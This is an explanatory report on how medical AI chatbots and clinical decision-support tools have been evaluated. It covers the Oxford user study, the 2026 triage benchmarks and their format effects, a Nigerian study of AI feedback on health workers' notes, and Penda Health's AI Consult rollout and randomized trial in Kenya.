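The conversations show that correct answers were lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full text, but in about 69% when they talked to participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers in no more than about 34% of cases, so more correct answers were lost after the chatbot had named them than before.

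To study the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario complained of severe stomach pains but did not say where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

A missing detail could change the advice. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

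The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". The users in later trials in Nigeria and Kenya were clinicians, who ought to be better at choosing among suggestions.

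### Why exam scores and simulated users gave no warning

A test that is too easy can still be useful if its scores rise and fall with those of real users, because testers can then allow for the difference. Bean and colleagues checked this for each of the ten scenarios and three models by comparing participants' scores with the model's score on MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, 236 in total. The exam score was higher than the participants' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the course of action. But a higher exam score did not go with a higher score for participants. In several comparisons the model got over 80% of the exam questions right and its users got under 20% of their answers right. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since the team found only six questions on tinnitus, for example.

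Simulated users looked more promising. The team gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. The team ran ten conversations for each scenario and model, 300 in total.

The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. The slope of the line relating real scores to simulated ones would have been 1 if the two had risen point for point. For choosing a course of action, it was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, it was zero or slightly negative, so higher simulated scores did not go with higher real ones.

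One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. The simulation was run ten times for each combination of scenario and model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Ten different people who each had a 43% chance of being right, the study's average, would all be right or all be wrong less than 1% of the time.

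Another likely reason is that GPT-4o has extensive medical knowledge, whatever its instructions. It can identify which details in a scenario matter and which of the chatbot's suggestions fits them, two tasks that the human participants found difficult. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

Later simulators are designed to be more realistic. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to what the simulated patient says, which lowered the accuracy of Meditron-70B, a medical model, from 78.4% to 62.8%. Human raters gave the conversations high marks. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of triage chatbots already in service, partner organizations helped match the simulated users to the people they serve. Simulated conversations can still produce the wrong failure rate even if they look realistic to raters. Checking this requires running the same scenarios with people and comparing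 the scores, as the Oxford team did.

Until a simulator passes that check, it is best used to find faults with little effort, not to estimate how often they will happen. Automatic searches were used the same way to test aircraft collision warnings.

### What human users add, and what invented cases leave out

Adding human users and a control group to a scenario test shows whether people do better with the chatbot than without it, and it need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. The doctors' and researchers' time adds to the cost, but a company that offers medical advice to millions of people can afford it.

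The study still falls short of field validation, because nobody in it was ill. Participants could not check whether their stomach hurt more when they pressed it, or answer a question about a symptom the scenario did not mention. They were also not frightened. Real patients might try harder to describe their symptoms, or might panic and leave more out, so it is hard to say whether their results would be better or worse. Because nobody was treated, the study could measure only decisions, not recovery or death. Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots in more realistic conditions once they succeed in scenarios.

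### Triage tests of 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers at a New York medical school published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent one. They tested triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

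*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage benchmark, it recommended more urgent care than necessary in 64.8% of the cases that needed only care at home. It sent no non-emergency patients to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). When its advice was too urgent, it typically suggested a doctor's appointment to somebody who could have rested at home.

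The 52% figure comes from only four cases, each tested in 16 versions, with 33 of the 64 answers wrong. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these were the only unambiguous emergencies among the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Answers to slightly different versions of one case are not independent, so the test provides little evidence about emergencies in general.

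The original test also used an exam format, in which the chatbot had to reply with one of four letters, could not ask questions, and could use only the information in the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of all 60 cases on six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

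| Format | All 60 cases: urgency within the accepted range | Four emergencies: too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The same models thus failed on the same four emergencies 17% or 50% of the time, depending on the format. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day. The four-letter scale had no option between care within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now, and the graders assigned this advice to the slower option.

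In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when answering in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 out of 25 with lettered options to 25 out of 25 in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

So neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often a chatbot would endanger a patient, but that doesn't mean the chatbots are safe. Advice to see a doctor today may be too slow for somebody who is about to stop breathing. On the emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care only if some further check or symptom required it. That may be sensible medical advice, but it relies on the patient to do the check and interpret it correctly. *CARE-Bench* raises a similar worry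 about replies that mix home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. None of these tests had a human reader, so none measured what people would do after reading such a reply.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found that newer models were not better overall. The best score was 78%. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes related results in which only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor will miss few emergencies, but it can't help people decide whether they need to go.

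A chatbot's answers can be consistent and still be unsafe. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a simulated test in Japanese, reducing the randomness in a model's text generation made its answers more repeatable, but the model still underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs.

### The developers' replies, and whether the gap has narrowed

OpenAI objected to both studies. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the triage test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that patients can answer questions and add context during a conversation with ChatGPT Health. It also said only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

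In response to the Oxford study, OpenAI cited internal data and said that it had retired the model tested and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. According to the company's figures, current ChatGPT models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*). Meta, which makes Llama, did not respond to the newspaper.

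OpenAI is right that banning questions makes a triage test unrealistic. But the Oxford participants could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, and they still did much worse than the models did when given a single complete message. Conversation helps only if it brings out the missing facts and the user then understands the answer. More follow-up questions should bring out more of those facts, but they would not obviously help the user understand the answer.

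The best evidence on follow-up questions comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini. The users described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four had the model gather more information before its final answer, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher than the user-led version's. An answer counted as correct if the patient's diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions.

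Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbot, though they could not question or examine the patients. The study judged accuracy against the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 people (9%) reported one.

Using real symptoms is a big advance on invented cases. But the study scored the chatbot's list, not what users believed afterwards or whether they went to the right place for care, and it had no group without a chatbot. It is good evidence that a better interview can reduce the first loss, but it did not measure the second.

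Google has also tried a diagnostic chatbot in a clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). The chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while doctors watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This was early live use with no comparison group, and patients at home have no doctor watching. By the 3/n rule, 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3%.

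Researchers would have to repeat the Oxford comparison with human users and stronger models to find out whether the gap has narrowed. No such result appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest candidate is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that compared AI assistance with ordinary internet searches on written cases. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results seem to be available.

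One of Bean's co-authors argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the same problems remain, citing triage studies of newer systems. The 2026 triage tests described above can't settle that because they had no users. Chatbots that now ask more questions probably lose less information at the start of the conversation, but there is no comparable evidence about what people take away at the end. Repeating the study would require new scenarios, since the Oxford team has published its ten and newer models may have learned from them.

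## AI advice in Nigerian clinics, judged from notes and at the bedside

Unlike the Oxford chatbot study, in which nobody was ill, a study in early 2025 tested AI advice with real patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, and had a physician examine every patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), who report the results in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, knew of only two earlier studies of language models in working clinics, one of them in Kenya. In both, experts judged the care by reading the records afterwards. The Kano team also had experts read records, and compared their judgments with those of the physicians who had seen the patients. The experts thought the advice had improved the health workers' plans, but the physicians saw little or no improvement.

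The advice went to community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma that concentrates on outreach, basic treatment and maternal health. In understaffed public clinics they are sometimes the main provider. Each visit had five steps:

1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a note with the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan. The plan could make a drug conditional on a test result.
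2. The clinic's software sent the note to a language model, which replied with feedback. The health worker could then revise the note.
3. A physician examined the same patient from scratch, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms.
5. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at the test results and rated the health worker's two notes, without knowing which one came after the feedback.

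The patient received only the physician's treatment. This design falls between a silent trial and early live use, because staff saw and reacted to the advice but bad advice could not harm anyone. It also gives a clean comparison, since the same health worker wrote both notes about the same patient.

### Four ways to judge a plan

The on-site physicians judged whether each plan was completely appropriate and what harm it might do, and estimated how much healthy time the patient would lose by following it instead of the physician's own plan. To guide these estimates, the researchers gave them a scale of typical mistakes. On this scale, an adult loses about two and a half hours from a needless antibiotic for a viral cold, nine weeks from untreated simple malaria, and 23 years from the wrong antibiotic for septic shock.

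The second measure was agreement with the physician's own plan. The researchers counted the drugs and diagnoses that appeared in one plan but not the other. This method doesn't require anyone to judge the health worker's note, but it assumes that the physician was right and gives a trivial mismatch the same weight as a dangerous one.

The third check was laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's judgment of the plan but covered only three conditions. For the fourth, three academic doctors from Kano's university and teaching hospital read the notes for 59 patients, with two of them reading each patient's notes.

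The study covered 660 visits, but the analysis of the on-site physicians' ratings uses only 491. Until 25 February, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted note first. Physicians were about 7 percentage points less likely to pick a note as the less harmful one if they had read it first, so including the early ratings would have made the AI look better than it was. The researchers discarded those ratings and kept all 660 visits for comparisons that needed no rating.

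### What changed, and what the physicians thought of it

Health workers often acted on the feedback, changing the prescriptions in 54% of notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said it had helped them provide better care after 95% of visits, and reported an error in it after only 0.5%. They had to write an explanation to report an error, which may have discouraged them. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered a question about errors said the feedback had contained some.

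The physicians found something wrong with about 64% of the unassisted plans, so there was plenty to improve. With the feedback, that share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. The physicians considered the assisted and unassisted plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and their preferences for the rest were split almost evenly.

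A few details did change. Plans missing a drug became 2.5 percentage points less common, and plans missing care instructions 2.2 points less common, but tests the physician considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell by 0.9 points from 2.9%. That is about four plans out of 450, too few to tell whether the drop is real, though a real drop would matter more than the other changes.

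Agreement with the physician's own plan hardly changed after the feedback. The share of notes containing a drug that the physician did not prescribe fell from 81% to 80%, and the share missing a drug that the physician did prescribe fell from 66% to 64%.

The laboratory results in the table below show where the feedback helped and where it didn't. "Found" means the plan included a test for a patient who turned out to have the condition. Patients without matching symptoms count as not having it unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

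| Condition | Patients who had it | Found before feedback | Found after feedback | Found by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 13, with 313 tests | 12, with 290 tests | 9, with 138 tests |
| Urinary infection | 15 of 354 | 2, with 27 tests | 3, with 41 tests | 3, with 14 tests |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 4, with 41 tests | 5, with 65 tests | 4, with 20 tests |

The feedback cut some unnecessary malaria tests, which is a saving in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. For urinary infection, it led to 14 more tests, which found one more case. Abaluck and colleagues think this could be worthwhile at about 50 cents a test. For anaemia, it led to 24 more tests, which also found only one more case. Testing 24 eligible patients at random would have found two or three, so the model was not selecting the right patients. Treatment for the three conditions did not measurably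 improve.

The one malaria case that the assisted plans lost shows how advice can go wrong when a health worker applies it to the plan. The model had told the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

### The academic readers disagreed

The researchers chose the 59 patients for academic review because the physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. These patients are therefore not typical, but both groups of doctors rated the same notes. The figures below account for reading order.

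| Rating of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic doctors | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, before and after feedback | 63%, then 48% | 93%, then 90% |
| Risk of long-term harm, before and after | 20%, then 12% | 47%, then 41% |
| Assisted plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Unassisted plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academic doctors preferred the assisted plan about three times as often as the unassisted one. The on-site physicians slightly preferred the unassisted plan, but with 59 patients that difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups agreed on whether a plan risked short-term harm barely more often than they would have by guessing.

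When the researchers went through the notes by hand, most of the difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model kept recommending that health workers deal with it, and the academic doctors gave it much more credit for this than the physicians did. The researchers had instructed the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in their sample of its feedback, for a patient with a painful leg joint, the first item is to recheck a reading of 163/107 and treat it if it stays high.

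Either group could be right. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that somebody who came in with a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets for years. The study doesn't show which group was right, because nobody followed up with the patients.

### What a reader of the record cannot see

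Reading a patient's note afterwards is close to an internal coherence check. The reader can see whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms in the note and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis. But the note can still make sense if the health worker never asked about a symptom or wrote down the wrong answer.

Suppose a woman has been exhausted for two months but mentions only a headache, and the health worker doesn't ask about anything else. The note describes a headache and recommends a painkiller. The model suggests a safer dose and advice about when to come back, and the health worker adds both. A reader will probably prefer the revised note, which does handle the headache better. But the model and the reader have only the note, which gives no sign that she needed a test for anaemia. A physician who asks how she has been sleeping and working might find this out in a minute.

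Notes are often wrong in this way. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors in the United States through 180 visits. The observers could confirm only 53% of the checkable physical examinations in the records, and 38.5% of the body systems that the doctors said they had asked about. The second figure is low partly because of a stock phrase saying that all other systems were normal. Without that phrase, it is 54%. The records were also much more reliable for examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers could not confirm only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat.

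Records also leave things out. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared 49 recorded visits with their notes and found that 31 notes accurately reflected the problems the patient had raised. Using AI to review the notes doesn't solve this, because AI judges are good at checking what a note contains but poor at noticing what it leaves out, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

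But missing information can't be the whole explanation in Kano, because the academic doctors also had the physician's note and the test results. Most people who review records have less information. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5, rate the harm in place of the on-site physicians for the larger group of patients, and its ratings showed only small reductions that could be chance. So the evidence that record readers overrate AI advice comes from 59 unusual patients and a dispute about blood pressure. That is reason to distrust a test that relies on record review alone, but it doesn't show how far off such a test will be. In another Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, reviewers who had only the answers to judge preferred those that health workers had written with ChatGPT's help.

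### Giving the model the physician's observations

To test whether poor notes were the main problem with the advice, the researchers created better notes by combining the physician's account of the symptoms and findings with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They ran these notes through the same model with the same instructions, then used GPT-5 to sort the new suggestions by whether following them would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's.

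The advice on laboratory tests improved. Suggestions that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and suggestions that would move it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on prescriptions did not change measurably. Across all suggestions, the model still made about 1.2 per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, compared with 1.3 before.

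Better observations therefore closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the model's poor judgment, and some may come from facts the physician noticed but didn't write down either. The combined note also kept the health worker's diagnosis, which could have steered the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes that effect in simulated conversations.

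### Health workers as a filter

The usual defence of imperfect advice is that a person will reject the bad parts. The researchers had told the health workers that the feedback might be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan towards the physician's, 35% would have moved it away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions.

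Dividing the suggestions they followed by the suggestions they received shows how well they chose:

| Type of suggestion | Followed, if it led towards the physician's plan | Followed, if it led away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms, history and examination | 24% | 23% |

Overall, health workers were almost as likely to follow an unhelpful suggestion as a helpful one. They had some success in telling the two apart for prescriptions and considerable success for patient advice, but almost none for laboratory tests. The overall figure looks worse than the figures for these categories because health workers rarely followed suggestions to ask more questions or examine the patient further, which were usually good. Those suggestions were the most likely to fill gaps in the notes. GPT-5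 judged which suggestions they had followed by comparing the notes, so it would have missed a question that a health worker asked but did not record.

Perfectly filtering the model's suggestions would not have fixed the system either. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) found in a preliminary analysis that the suggestions addressed fewer than one in ten of the differences between the health worker's plan and the physician's.

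More training helps people resist bad advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

Citing a source for a model's advice can make physicians more willing to follow it without helping them judge whether it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without a citation.

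### How much weight the result can bear

The physicians are a doubtful standard for some illnesses. They missed 12 of the 15 urinary infections and 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia when they first ordered tests. If the model recommended a test that the physician should have ordered but didn't, the agreement measure counted that against the model. This problem affects the ratings less, because the physicians had seen the laboratory results by then, and it doesn't affect the laboratory comparison at all. The laboratory comparison also found little benefit, which is the best reason to believe the physicians, but there is no such check for the other illnesses.

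The physicians could also sometimes tell which notes the AI had helped with. Excluding those who were unsure, they guessed correctly 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a note more favorably if they believed the AI had helped with it. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The health workers were working beyond their usual role, and said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. This gave the AI more room to help, but the cases were also harder than those they would normally see in a community clinic. Sautmann and colleagues add that these health workers were better trained than most, and that the study missed the malaria season. The advice might help more, or do more harm, in a clinic that sees malaria every day.

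The trial used an old model. Its registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), identifies the model as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, although the *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2025) calls it GPT4. Newer models would probably give better advice on the same notes, but they would still lack any information the health worker had failed to ask for, unless they took part in the consultation.

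Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that takes part in the consultation, listening to the conversation and suggesting questions while the patient is still talking. Thirteen Spanish family doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The patients were simulated, the doctors had no other reference material, and at least one author is affiliated with the product's maker. The design is still more promising than a single comment on a finished note, and somebody should test it using the Kano team's approach.

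In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable for a health ministry deciding what to buy in early 2026, but less so as a forecast. The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans. They might have accepted suggestions more casually than they would with a patient's health at stake, or checked them more carefully because researchers were watching. Every patient got the physician's treatment, so the study could not measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner on an assisted plan. The clinics would have had to treat some patients on the assisted plans and others on the unassisted ones to measure that.

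## AI advice in Kenyan clinics, from fewer recorded errors to a randomized trial

A trial in Kenya, unlike the Kano study, has tried to measure whether AI advice helps patients recover. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Since 2024 it has used AI Consult, a tool in which an OpenAI language model checks the notes clinicians type during a visit. In 2025, reviewers found fewer errors in the records of clinicians who had the tool, but in 2026 the randomized trial reported no clear improvement in their patients' outcomes.

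### From a button to a background check

In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to send their notes to the model and then read its reply. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, mainly for difficult cases. Because a clinician who is confident but wrong doesn't press the button, the researchers recommended a design that runs automatically.

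Penda's own quality team checked 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice. This gave the company's leaders the confidence to expand the tool, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But in a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan doctors read the records of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Some errors came from local shorthand. The model once read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

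Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. Penda's review had 99 usable cases, because one of its 100 had too little information to judge. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful reply about once in 3,000 tries. Part of the difference may arise because the larger review covered only the longest of the tool's reply formats, but the reviewers probably also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Even within the larger review, one doctor contributed 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns.

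The same review found that harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 58% of cases, while clinicians acted on helpful advice in only 22%. This comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, because in many of the major cases the model had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, and a clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing.

Penda advertised for the 30 reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began rolling out the second version. It therefore expanded the tool based on its own audit, before the outside doctors had read any cases.

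The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still decides what to do.

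Korom and colleagues describe several faults that Penda found by trying the tool out. At first the tool checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. Acknowledging a red alert could also trigger another check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. One fault appeared only in live use, when so many clinicians used the tool at once that it slowed down. Staff sitting with clinicians at every clinic saw that replies were arriving too late, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

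### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. For the other half, the software ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Penda compared the two groups' shares of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one section still gave a red alert.

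After a month, the clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who could not. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their own left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it.

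A red alert can disappear because the patient's care improved or because only the note did. If the model flags that the record contains no chest examination, the clinician can examine the chest or simply type that it was normal. Korom and colleagues present no evidence that clinicians made up findings, but coaching them to reduce red alerts encourages both responses.

The silent alerts also raised an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The software had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination, but nobody treating the patient could see them. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with the tool. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The model had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. Neither case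 proves that the advice would have saved the patient.

### Fewer errors in the notes

The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April; 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. To judge the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool at all. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

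The main results cover the period after 1 March, when the coaching began. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
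| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, the study projects 22,000 fewer visits with diagnostic errors and 29,000 fewer with treatment errors. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in both types of error were small enough to be due to chance. The result applies to the software together with a management campaign, so a clinic that only installs the software shouldn't expect the same reductions.

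The reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits, which suggests they were strict. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The high rates matter most for the projected totals, since a 13% reduction prevents fewer errors where errors are rarer. The reviewers also agreed with each other only modestly. Their agreement score on whether a treatment error was present was 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind doesn't create a difference, but it makes a real one harder to detect.

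A bias towards fuller notes could create an apparent reduction in errors. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physician reviewers saw only the notes, and Abaluck and colleagues argue that a reader of the record cannot see what the clinician failed to notice. Language models that graded the same kind of records found a reduction in treatment errors of about 20%, which was larger than the reduction the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly, because a language model had been checking their notes all along.

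OpenAI funded the study, chose the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded reviewers limit how much these interests could affect the result, but the companies with the most to gain also chose how to measure success.

Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visit, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

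### A trial that followed the patients

A separate trial began four days after the rollout study ended. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it with money from the Gates Foundation, and researchers in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham carried it out with Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) state in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

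The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized clinicians instead of patients so that what clinicians learned from the alerts would not affect care in the comparison group. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research staff called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in.

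The main outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Before enrolment, PATH published a summary of the plan, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (PATH, 2025), naming return visits and emergency care as its main concern.

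Among the 9,347 patients in the analysis, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, with a 95% range of 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The range runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

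### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The unadjusted odds ratio, about 1.08, favours working without the tool, but the adjusted figure favours the tool. Both can correctly describe the same data if the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but most of the patients seen with it are at the clinic where failures are common.

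| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The real groups were split very unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment also prevents a few busy clinicians with unusual results from dominating the total. Checking this explanation would require failure counts for each clinic and group.

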